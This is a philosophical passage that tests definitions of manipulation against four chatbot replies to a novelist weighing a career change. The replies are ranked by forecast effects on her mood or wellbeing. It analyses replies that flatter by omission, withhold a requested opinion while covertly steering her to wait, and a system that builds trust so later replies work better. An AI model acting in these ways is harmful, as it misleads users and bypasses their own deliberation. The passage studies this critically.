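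On the same account, much emotional influence is not manipulative. Noggle calls it moral persuasion when someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener gives their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment is doing therapy. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the person. Even A could be manipulative, if a developer who thought the weaknesses trivial put them first to frighten her.

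C should be judged by whether its gentler order brings her closer to a fair view of her chapter. Her better mood is welcome if A would have left her more crushed than its contents warrant, but it is a bad sign if she remembers only C's praise.

Whether D is manipulative depends on its questions. Asking how long her savings would last, or whether her employer would take her back, directs her attention to relevant facts, and Noggle would call that counsel. But he also lists leading questions as a way to create an impression without asserting anything. If D's questions suggest that she can't cope, or keep her too busy to notice that she never got her assessment, they lead her astray.

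Anne Barnhill (2014), in a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the influence must make someone fall short of the ideals in ways that typically work against that person's interests, or probably will in the case at hand. B meets this condition because it has the lowest six-month forecast of the four. D has the highest, so any shortfall it causes is forecast to serve the user's interests this time. D could still count as manipulative if shortfalls of that kind *typically* harm people, as being steered by someone with a concealed aim arguably does. A developer could use Barnhill's condition to defend D, but only if the forecast is right.

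The trickery account can explain why some sulking is manipulative, but it has trouble with other forms of pressure. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that her sympathy will give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. Her emotions then fall short of the ideal, even though she knows exactly what he wants. But parents who buy a phone to stop their child's nagging may have every fact right and feel only the irritation that nagging deserves. A man may likewise give in to emotional blackmail because he knows his friend really will withdraw her friendship. It is hard to identify a faulty belief or emotion in either of these cases.

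### Pressure short of coercion

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, is one of the earliest sustained philosophical treatments of manipulation, which it places between persuasion and force. In one example, a patient needs a drug, and his doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses it. He isn't convinced that taking it is best, but he takes it because he is intimidated and because agreeing seems likely to keep their relationship good. The doctor hasn't persuaded him, but she hasn't forced him either, since he could refuse without overwhelming difficulty.

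Their approach suggests a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at zero, coercion at the top, and manipulation in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver try to mark the boundary between manipulation and coercion. They propose that coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them, and that manipulative pressure is weaker.

Pressure short of coercion can't be the complete definition of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring or threatening him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept that manipulation also takes other forms. They claim at most that such pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative, and even that may be too broad. An employer who offers a bonus for weekend work makes refusal costly, but it would be odd to call every such offer manipulative.

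None of the four replies to the novelist penalizes the novelist for ignoring it, so on this account none is manipulative as it stands. That B doesn't count as manipulative shows that the account is incomplete. D could become manipulative on this account if the chatbot kept asking every evening until postponing was the easiest way to make it stop.

The relationship also matters. The patient gives in partly to stay on good terms with his doctor, and a user can want the same with a chatbot. If the novelist saw her chatbot as a friend, the role that the training prompt in *RLVER* gave its model, she might put off resigning to avoid disappointing it. A forecast that accounted for her attachment would give D a better score for that reason.

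### Attempts to join them

Trickery and pressure seem to have little in common, so the simplest way to define manipulation to cover both is to join them with an "or". Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, beginning with the thesis that manipulation works by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a person's supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist, so his final definition lists only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

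B is manipulative under Rudinow's definition both because it misleads the novelist and because it plays on her wish to hear that she has talent. D is also manipulative if she mistakes its questions for curiosity, or if they play on her nervousness. C is manipulative only if it is a weakness to be hurt by criticism that comes first. If it is, most kind people also manipulate others daily by delaying criticism.

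Deception, however, isn't always manipulative. Rudinow describes a man at a fork in the road who sends travelers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. This doesn't seem to be manipulation, and Rudinow's reason is that the man uses the travelers' existing goal rather than trying to change it. In Todd's version, the man tells them that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so they decide to go to Minsk instead. He has changed their goal by deceiving them, but they would probably still say that he had duped them, not manipulated them. Todd thinks the trick is too crude to count as manipulation because it relies only on people's general readiness to believe a stranger. If Todd is right, tailoring a false impression to one person's psychology brings it closer to manipulation, and a system that forecasts each user's reactions is well suited to such tailoring.

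An either-or definition also doesn't explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. Noggle's later book (2025) proposes the Mistake Account, according to which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In pressure, it is *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgment about what is best. For example, the nagged parents buy the phone even though they still think it is a bad idea.

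The weak point in Noggle's account is the claim that pressure always works through akrasia. Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it remains to be seen whether this claim will convince people. The case of the doctor's patient challenges it. The patient may sensibly judge that he will need the doctor's goodwill for years and that keeping it is worth taking the drug. He would then be acting on his own judgment and making no obvious mistake, yet Faden, Beauchamp and King still seem right to call the case manipulative.

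The account is more helpful with D, because it separates three things that could happen when the novelist answers the questions. She might think about her savings and conclude that she should wait, which involves no mistake. She might wait because the questions have convinced her, falsely, that nobody changes career at her age. Or she might still believe that she should resign on Monday but lose her nerve. D manipulates her in the last two cases. The table of forecasts doesn't distinguish the three cases, since she stays in her job in all of them.

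On Massimo Renzo's (2025) account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, and does so by exploiting her capacity to deliberate. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) contrasts this with hitting someone on the head or getting her drunk. Those methods also stop her from responding to reasons, but by disabling her deliberation, whereas a manipulator needs her to deliberate. Tom Sawyer's friends, for example, decide for themselves to paint the fence because Tom has faked enthusiasm for the job.

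The interference can succeed in two ways. A manipulator might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose a policy against workplace discrimination, which he has good reason to support. Or she might get him to support the policy only to impress the boss. In the second case he does the right thing for the wrong reason, and Renzo still counts it as manipulation.

Renzo's verdict on D therefore differs from the one Barnhill's condition suggests. Suppose the novelist should wait, because her savings are thin. If D's questions make her see this, they have helped her respond to her reasons. If they merely unsettle her until she puts the decision off, she has done the right thing for the wrong reason, and D has manipulated her, though to her advantage. This leaves open whether the manipulation would be wrong.

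Renzo also shows why someone may be unable to tell that they are being manipulated. In his example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In a second version, an optical illusion misleads her, and in a third, Al believes the evidence he gives her. Bianca reasons equally well in all three and can't tell the first from the third. Renzo accepts the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that Bianca is no less autonomous when Al manipulates her than when the illusion misleads her. But he holds that manipulation still matters morally, because it can shift liability for the resulting harm from Bianca to Al.

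So the text of a chatbot's reply doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. A friend who had noticed only the chapter's strengths could send the novelist the same words as B. The novelist would be misled either way, but only the developer in this example knew what was missing from B and wanted her not to hear it.

Accounts like Renzo's leave open what counts as a reason. If the novelist's reasons come from her own plans and values, getting her to postpone may go against them. If they come from whatever will in fact make her better off, she has reason to postpone. A developer who accepted the second answer and trusted the six-month forecast could easily conclude that D served her reasons, whatever she thought of them.

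### A concept without sharp borders

Cohen suspects that definitions of manipulation keep failing because no single feature unites everything we call manipulation. His description of an ordinary morning includes several things he regards as manipulation: an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, a child who agrees to get dressed because it will show that she is grown up, and a cheerful "Good morning!" to a grouchy landlord.

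In the rest of his 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases. His guiding image is operating a person like a mechanism. Features that strengthen the resemblance include intending to influence the person in that way, getting into their head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and a lack of transparency. Unwanted effects and departures from what people would expect in the situation also strengthen it. No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and manipulation has no clear starting point.

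On this view, B and D score high for different reasons. B exploits a vulnerability and leaves the novelist ignorant of her chapter's faults, which she would not want. D conceals its aim and departs from what she expected, because she asked for an opinion and got questions. C shows fewer of the features, and A the fewest. The comparison to a mechanism also fits the selection procedure itself, which treats each reply as an input and looks for the one with the best output. Even if a system chose a perfectly frank reply this way, its choice would still look a little like operating the reader.

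Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also holds that manipulation serves as a "social lubricant", which helps people cooperate and get past psychological barriers where reasoning would fail or backfire. For example, it is kind to calm someone's insecurities so that she can join a conversation, and this counts as manipulation in his sense.

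People usually use the word as a criticism, though, and a definition that covers so much kindness no longer explains the criticism. But Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, also give an argument on Cohen's side, which they take from Allen Wood. When someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it manipulates people" sounds like an informative answer. If "manipulative" already meant "wrongly influencing", the answer would only repeat that something is wrong.

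Jongepier and Klenk also question the method behind all these definitions. Philosophers test them against their own intuitions about invented cases, and those intuitions may be peculiar to educated people in rich Western countries. Jongepier and Klenk still think manipulation can be studied, just as geologists study mountains without an exact rule for when a hill becomes one. But they point out that if no single feature is common to all cases of manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of them. A critic who calls D manipulative would still have to say which of its features is objectionable, such as its concealed aim or its failure to answer the user's question.

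### The accounts applied to the four replies

| Account | A: weaknesses first | B: strengths only | C: strengths first | D: questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | If the order exploits a bias | Yes, if it works on a vulnerability |
| Noggle's trickery account | No | Yes | If she underrates the weaknesses | If the questions mislead or distract her |
| Barnhill's version | No | Yes | Doubtful, as it benefits her | Doubtful, as it benefits her |
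| Pressure | No | No | No | Only if it keeps pressing |
| Rudinow's definition | No | Yes | If it plays on a weakness | Yes, if the questions pass for curiosity |
| Mistake Account | No | Yes | If she underrates the weaknesses | If she waits by mistake or against her judgment |
| Renzo's account | No | Yes | If she underrates the weaknesses | If she waits for the wrong reason |
| Cohen's cluster view | Least | Strongly | Slightly | Strongly |

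A is not manipulative on any of the accounts, or is as close to that as Cohen's scale allows, while B is manipulative on all of them except the pressure account. On most accounts B's low wellbeing score is irrelevant, because even if the novelist resigned, got lucky and flourished, B would still have withheld something she needed to know when she decided. Only Barnhill's version requires that the influence tend to go against her interest.

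The choice of definition matters most for D. If the chatbot said openly that it hoped to make her wait, and then asked questions that rattled her into waiting, Susser and colleagues would have to say it wasn't manipulative, because nothing was hidden. Renzo would object that she waited for the wrong reason. If the chatbot instead kept its aim secret but asked only sensible questions about her savings and her job, Renzo would have little to object to, but Rudinow could still object that it deceived her about its purpose. If neither version deceived her or led her into a mistake, Barnhill would not object to either.

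On most of the accounts, the answer for C depends on whether the novelist still takes the weaknesses seriously after reading the praise. Neither her mood nor her six-month wellbeing score shows this.

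## Is it manipulation if every sentence is true and relevant?

The novelist's case has so far involved a developer who knows what each reply leaves out. In practice nobody checks a chatbot's replies before users read them, and a system that ranks replies by forecast needs no information about a reply except its predicted effect. Suppose such a system sends the novelist reply A because A has the highest score. Everything in A is true and bears on her decision, but the system would have sent flattery if flattery had scored higher. There is a short argument that it has manipulated her anyway:

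1. Influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it chooses what to say by how well it will work, without regard to whether it gives the other person good reasons.
2. A system that ranks replies only by their forecast effects chooses them in this way.
3. Its influence is therefore manipulative, even when its replies are true and relevant.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

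### Reasons as levers

Premise 1 builds on a 1995 essay on political manipulation by the philosopher Claudia Mills. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, quotes her remark that manipulators are interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If the novelist has little money saved, that fact justifies waiting. A remark that nobody changes career at her age might make her wait just as surely, but it wouldn't justify waiting.

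Mills herself would not accept the conclusion, because she defines manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and a true and relevant reply doesn't do that. Gorin replies that her definition conflicts with her remark that manipulators treat reasons as levers, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

Gorin's example is Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions and knows that she can't win on that issue. She has pollsters find out which policies are popular, adopts them whatever she thinks of them, and argues for them persuasively. He also stipulates that these policies happen to be the right ones. Her voters therefore do what they have good reason to do, and do it for those reasons, but Green still seems to have manipulated them.

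In another of Gorin's cases, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure his listener will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the good advice was still manipulative. A chatbot that planned over many conversations could similarly send honest replies early on because they raise the user's trust and so make later replies more effective.

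However, Green conceals what she will do in office, and the other man conceals the lie he is preparing. A candidate could instead announce that she chose her policies for their popularity and then give the arguments for them. She would be using reasons for their effect just as much as Green does, but it is much less clear that she would be manipulating anyone. Gorin's cases show that people can manipulate with good reasons, but not that indifference to the quality of reasons is enough to make an influence manipulative, as premise 1 requires.

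In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Influence is *reason-tracking* if it works by showing people considerations that really bear on what they think, feel or do. Green's speeches track reasons only by luck, because she would have argued for different policies, whatever their merits, if the polls had been different.

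### Negligent influence

Michael Klenk makes this indifference the defining feature of manipulation. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, holds that a person acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions are met:

- She aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

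The second condition concerns the method, so a manipulator may still care whether the other person has good reasons to act. Parents know that their child has reason to eat vegetables, and designers of nudges may know the same about office workers. Both are manipulative on this definition if they use whatever method gets the vegetables eaten. A system that maximizes the novelist's wellbeing in six months also counts as manipulative. It aims at something she has reason to want, but it would send D whether or not D's questions helped her see why she should wait.

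In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk considers defining negligence by the outcome instead, so that a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether the change he seeks is reasonable for the other person. He rejects this because a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits without caring about the goals of everyone who reads it, and he isn't manipulating them. Klenk also says that a picture or a display of emotion, not just dry argument, can reveal reasons if it helps someone recognize them and act on them, so the warmer opening of reply C doesn't count against it.

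Klenk acknowledges that the definition makes many ordinary sales manipulative, because the seller isn't trying to reveal the buyer's reasons. He accepts this because he uses "manipulation" neutrally and thinks it is often permissible, for example with young children. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renames the view "indifference", because "careless" had made people think of lazy manipulators instead of scheming ones. He also says it remains a challenge to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

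Klenk's definition makes premise 1 true, but it also makes the conclusion much less damaging. If manipulation is often harmless, a developer could admit that the chatbot manipulates the novelist and ask what is wrong with that.

### Reasoning with people and managing them

One answer draws on Strawson's essay about free will, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which contrasts two attitudes people take toward each other. In ordinary relationships, they take part as equals and feel gratitude, resentment or hurt depending on the goodwill they find in each other. In what Strawson calls the objective attitude, they see someone as a subject for treatment, "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude toward another person can talk and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

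When a procedure that ranks replies only by their predicted effect on the user sends reply A, it is fair to call this pretending to reason. The reply consists of reasons, but it was chosen for its predicted score, which is the kind of information people consult when they are managing someone.

Strawson also explains why this could matter to the novelist even though an honest friend would have given her the same text. If someone treads on my hand, he says, it may hurt just as much whether it was an accident or an act of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Similarly, we feel grateful to someone who meant to help us, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit us. If the novelist thanked the chatbot for being honest with her, she would be thanking it for something that played no part in its choice of reply.

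Strawson does not condemn the objective attitude. People take it toward those whose illness rules out ordinary relationships, and sometimes toward anyone, for relief from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy. Parents of young children have to combine the two attitudes, reasoning with the child more as it grows up. This suggests that managing the novelist would be easier to defend if she were in the middle of a psychotic episode. But she is a competent adult who has asked for an opinion, and a system that only manages her fails to treat her as one.

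### The objection from tact

Premise 1 may seem to condemn ordinary consideration for others. A friend who has read the chapter starts with what she liked, a teacher holds back the hardest criticism until a student can use it, and a therapist waits for the right session to raise a painful subject. They all choose their words partly by the effect they expect. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. It would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe, and a student can reasonably ask for such influence. Reply C also differs from A only in its order.

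The friend, however, decides what to tell the novelist on grounds other than its effect, and thinks about the effect when deciding how to say it. She wouldn't praise a dull scene just to cheer the novelist up, or leave out the weaknesses if the novelist had asked for them. Premise 1 doesn't apply to her, because she cares whether she is giving good reasons.

The teacher's case is different, because she may choose an explanation entirely by its effect. She wants the student to understand, and nobody can understand a theorem from an explanation that gets it wrong. This is a problem for premise 2, because a system could rank replies only by their effects and still not be indifferent to reasons if $U$, the score it maximizes, measured how well the novelist understood her chapter and her finances.

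Premise 2 is therefore too general, though it fits systems that score mood, such as *RLVER*, or persuasion, such as Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbot. A developer who wanted to score understanding instead would need a good measure of it. Asking the novelist whether she understands her situation would not be enough, because a fluent but misleading reply could make her say yes.

A therapist may sometimes go beyond tact. Gorin describes a doctor whose patient is so depressed that she has difficulty making the decision that fits her own settled judgment, so the doctor words the options to lead her to it. He counts this as manipulation but sees nothing wrong in it, because the patient can't respond properly to reasons at the time and the decision is well supported from her own point of view. Neither condition clearly holds for the novelist, who can weigh reasons and whose settled judgment,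 as far as anyone knows, is that she should resign.

### What she learns and how she hears it

The case of Jones, who bumps his rival off the crowded subway car, shows that a developer can't defend a deliberate choice of order just by pointing out that some order is unavoidable. Not every deliberate choice is suspect, though. If Jones knew he would bump into somebody and just as deliberately leaned away from a passenger with a broken arm, nobody would object. The shove is wrong because of what he uses it for. A developer likewise has to justify an order of presentation by what it does for the reader.

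The friend's way of choosing suggests what could count as one. It matters whether a system uses its forecast to decide *how* to tell the novelist something or *what* she gets to know. If A and C are the only candidates, the system sends C, which scores higher on both measures. She learns the same facts as she would from A, so the forecast affects only how she hears the assessment. If B and D are also candidates, the system always picks one of them, so the forecast determines what she learns.

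This distinction doesn't settle every case, as another of Gorin's examples shows. Ms. Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He doesn't want to hurt her by saying that it would be futile, so he tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 percent do. She concludes that it is too risky and "refuses" it. Both figures convey the same fact, so the doctor has chosen only how to put it. Gorin still judges that the doctor manipulated her, assuming that she would have kept demanding the treatment if she had heard the other figure.

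The problem is that the wording changed Ms. Jackson's decision when the information gave her no reason to change it. One way to detect this is to imagine showing the person both versions. If Ms. Jackson saw that 10 percent dying means 90 percent surviving, she would probably demand the treatment again. If the novelist read A after C and her view of the chapter stayed the same, C's order only made the criticism easier to take. If A made her think much worse of the chapter, either C led her to underrate its weaknesses or A led her to overrate them. To find out which, someone would have to compare both reactions with the chapter itself, because a mood score doesn't measure their accuracy.

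### A counterfactual test

Klenk expresses his definition as a conditional. Someone who isn't manipulating would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. He applies the idea to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders to be mindful, and asks whether its designers would have chosen those messages even if they gave users no reason to be mindful. If so, because the messages keep people using the app, they are manipulative. (Klenk's own wording makes "no" the incriminating answer, but his definition requires "yes".)

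For a chatbot, the test is whether the system would still have picked the reply if its content had been misleading or irrelevant. An engineer can check this by changing the content in that way, keeping the reply's predicted effect on the user the same, and seeing whether the system still sends it. To test for effect-based selection, the engineer instead changes the predicted effect and keeps the replies the same.

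The forecast has to stay fixed because misleading replies may often have worse forecasts. The novelist might discover in a month that the chatbot had misled her and feel terrible. A system that dropped a misleading reply because it predicted this reaction would be acting like Green, who would drop a sound policy if it polled badly.

A system that ranks only by mood or six-month wellbeing fails the test with all four replies:

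- **A:** Suppose that A and B are the only candidates and the system maximizes six-month wellbeing, so that A wins by 60 to 45. If A's real weaknesses gave way to invented ones and its forecast stayed at 60, the system would still send it.
- **B:** No change is necessary, because B already misleads by omission, and a system that maximizes mood sends it.
- **C:** With only A and C to choose from, the system would still send C if it opened by praising qualities that the chapter lacks.
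- **D:** It is already beside the point as an answer to someone who asked for an opinion. If its questions about savings became insinuations about her age, the system would still send it at a forecast of 68.

A friend who chose C after deciding to give the novelist a full and honest assessment would pass the test, since she would not have sent the version with false praise. The test is of little use to the novelist, because it depends on how the reply was chosen and he or she sees only the words.

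Many systems combine a forecast with other criteria, so the reply they choose depends on the weights. Suppose a developer subtracts $p$ points from any reply that misleads the novelist or fails to answer her. If the system maximizes mood, B scores $80-p$ and D scores $65-p$, while C keeps its 55, so the system sends C only if $p$ is more than 25. If it maximizes six-month wellbeing, D scores $68-p$ against C's 62, so any penalty above 6 is enough. But with either goal, the system will still mislead her whenever the forecast gain from doing so exceeds the penalty.

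The developer could instead remove every misleading or irrelevant reply before ranking the rest. The system as a whole would then pass, although its ranking step would still be indifferent to reasons. Klenk discusses a similar case, in which someone can influence the ultra-logical Mr. Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons, but Klenk thinks it would be wrong to conclude that they can't be used to manipulate Spock. Klenk adds a condition that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons, but this doesn't help, because proofs always do.

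In the novelist's case, such a filter would still remove most of the danger if it judged whole replies. A filter that checked one sentence at a time would let B through, because every sentence in B is true and relevant.

A chatbot can also fail the test without manipulating anyone's decision. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulative influence from manipulated behavior, which he defines as behavior that an injustice explains. The content of a belief doesn't settle whether it was manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Suppose a pure ranking procedure sends the novelist reply A and she decides to wait. To call that decision manipulated, she would have to point to some wrong in how she reached it. She might say that the chatbot presented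 a reply as its honest opinion when it had selected that reply for its effect. If she had known about the ranking all along, it would be hard to identify a wrong.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

An engineer might object that this treats a calculation as if it had intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that make people buy or vote as the website's owner wants. The website could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, and philosophers disagree about what to call them when no person did.

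Saying that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does, has awkward results. If intent is irrelevant, an untrained system producing random text could manipulate someone by accident. If intent is essential and machines therefore can't manipulate, a person who chooses B manipulates the novelist but a program that chooses it doesn't, although B misleads her equally in both cases. Some philosophers look for a compromise. Jessica Pepp and colleagues hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influence.

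Klenk's later work replaces the manipulator's aim with a function. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm has the function of keeping people watching, so its influence on them is not accidental, and it chooses videos without regard to whether they have reason to watch them. On his view, that is enough for manipulation, whatever the engineers intended. In the 2022 article on careless influence, he even doubted that machines could influence people in any other way, since most machines could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. Chatbots can now set out the considerations for and against a plan, so whether they influence people carelessly depends less on their abilities than on what developers have them select for.

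Another option is to trace the manipulation to the designer. On this view, a system is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways, even if the designer didn't mean to manipulate anyone. This standard isn't unusually strict, because some philosophers require little more before they call a person manipulative. Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to try to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. A developer who trained a chatbot on mood scores and never checked whether its cheering replies were accurate would be reckless in Baron's sense. This option also has the practical advantage of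 assigning responsibility to someone who can change the system.

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might draw on: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition. In their working definition of *intent*, a system has it if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They add that intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status and doesn't relieve designers of responsibility.

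Intent in this sense is often hard to establish because the system's objective and its model of the world are hard to read from a neural network. Both are explicit when a system ranks replies by their predicted effects. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. Sending the top-ranked reply meets these conditions. Henry Ashton's definition also requires that the system can observe when the result occurs. A chatbot can get some idea of the novelist's mood from her next message, but it may never learn how she is doing in six months. It could then intend to cheer her up with B without intending, in Ashton's sense, to improve her life with D. A chatbot like the one in *RLVER* is harder to assess because it may not compare any replies when she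 writes to it.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires *covertness*. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. But the parents of the nagging teenager know about the nagging and don't agree to it, and nobody is coercing them. It is also unclear what the novelist would have to know for the influence not to be covert. She might know that she is talking to a chatbot but not that it ranks its replies, or know about the ranking but not what it maximizes.

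Incentive and intent belong to the system and are the same whichever of the four replies it sends. *Harm* depends on the reply and on the alternative it is compared with. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. If the novelist would otherwise have received A, B harms her because its six-month forecast is 15 points lower, while D benefits her because its forecast is 8 points higher. Carroll and colleagues note that some people would call D's kind of influence beneficial manipulation, while others would say that it still harms her by replacing her own deliberation.

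## Does aiming at the user's own good excuse it?

Reply D answers the novelist's request for an opinion with questions designed to make her postpone resigning, and it has the best six-month forecast of the four replies. Suppose the forecast is right and the developer aims only at her good. The novelist keeps her job for now, and six months later she is better off than she would have been with any other reply. If someone accused the developer of manipulating her, the developer could answer that the reply was for her own good and that it worked.

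### Mill and Dworkin

John Stuart Mill rejected this kind of defense for compulsion. His *harm principle*, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may force an adult to do something, or stop him from doing it, only to keep him from harming other people. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". But Mill accepted reasoning or even pleading with people who are about to make a mistake. The harm principle would forbid a chatbot from locking the novelist out of her email on Monday, but would allow it to tell her bluntly to keep her job. D neither stops her from resigning nor openly argues that she shouldn't.

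Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, suggests that an act or omission is paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

D meets the condition about consent even though the novelist never objected, because Dworkin includes people who don't know what someone is doing to them. It meets the condition about motive only by assumption, since a real company might also prefer cautious advice to avoid lawsuits. Dworkin asks whether the "only" in that condition is too strict.

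Interference is harder to establish. Dworkin's clear cases include lying and withholding information that the person has a right to, so the answer for D may depend on whether the novelist has a right to the opinion she asked for. He contrasts these cases with a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no right to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered. A developer could likewise say that users have no right to a chatbot's opinion of their writing. Even so, the novelist could fairly expect the chatbot to tell her that it was declining to give one.

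*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with someone's decision-making as well as her liberty, and acts that are indifferent to her values as well as acts against her will. D fits this definition more easily, because it is designed to change the user's decision, and her values don't affect the ranking unless someone has built them into the score.

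### Checking a choice or overriding it

Mill also imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this view *soft paternalism*, which allows protecting people from choices that are not voluntary or informed. A soft paternalist may hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, she has to let him cross, even if he means to die. *Hard paternalism* holds that it is sometimes right to override a choice that is voluntary and informed.

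For a user in acute crisis, the two views lead to much the same recommendation. If someone writes that he plans to kill himself tonight, despair may be distorting his judgment, and a chatbot can't rule this out from a few messages. Dworkin adds that because we all know we are liable to depression, we would all agree to short-term interventions to find out whether a suicidal person is depressed and try to treat it. These arguments would justify steering the user toward a crisis line, even with wording that the system chose for its predicted effect. They don't apply once the crisis has passed, so they don't justify managing his mood for months afterward. They also don't justify treating every emotional subject as an emergency, as some users accused ChatGPT's router of doing.

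The novelist shows no sign of being in crisis, and Mill puts the burden of proof on anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind. Soft paternalism would still let the chatbot check that she knows what first novels usually earn and what is wrong with her chapter. A and C do this by telling her. D might do part of it by asking about her savings, but a real check has to allow for either result. If she answered that she had two years' savings and knew the odds, a soft paternalist would accept her decision. A system that had sent D for its predicted effect would have reason to look for another question that might make her wait, and only hard paternalism could defend that.

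Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. *Weak paternalism* allows us to restrain a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. *Strong paternalism* allows us to correct mistaken values too. If the novelist wants above all to finish a good book, and would have to abandon it if she ran out of money, choosing D protects her goal from a bad plan. But if she would rather have a hard year of writing than a comfortable year without it, choosing D overrides what she values. The system would forecast 68 for D in both cases.

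### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, defend steering that makes people better off "as judged by themselves". They call their view libertarian paternalism, because it aims at people's good but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In one of their examples, Save More Tomorrow, employees commit part of their future raises to a pension. Giving up a raise they haven't yet received is less painful than taking a cut in their current pay, so they save more. Dworkin points out that nudges are supposed to concern means, not ends, and people who join such a program presumably want to save.

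This defense doesn't fit D well. D leaves the novelist free to resign, but it withholds the assessment she asked for, and postponing is not a goal she has expressed. The developer might reply that she will be grateful in six months. But "as judged by themselves" leaves open when the judging takes place. She thinks today that it is best to resign, but after half a year of steady pay she may think it was best to wait.

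Even nudges toward people's own goals may be disrespectful. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue this in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They understand autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Influence other than rational persuasion reduces this control, even when every option remains open, because it replaces the person's judgment with the nudger's.

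Hausman and Welch compare a seat belt law with an imaginary subliminal message that makes television viewers brush their teeth. They think the message may be the greater threat to liberty in a broad sense, although it forbids nothing. The law limits what drivers can do, but a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine knows why she is doing it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refused to help draft a resignation letter might treat the novelist with more respect than D does, because she would know about the refusal and could write the letter herself.

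They admit that rational persuasion is rarely pure, since a soft smile or an air of authority may sway people more than the argument does. But they see a large difference between trying to convince people with facts and trying to exploit their inattention. They also accept some deliberate influence, such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favoring either option. D differs from an ordinary cooling-off period, though a developer might claim that it merely gives the novelist time to cool off. An ordinary cooling-off period is a rule that people can know about in advance, and it ends on a fixed date. The novelist doesn't know that D is meant to delay her, and the delay has no set end.

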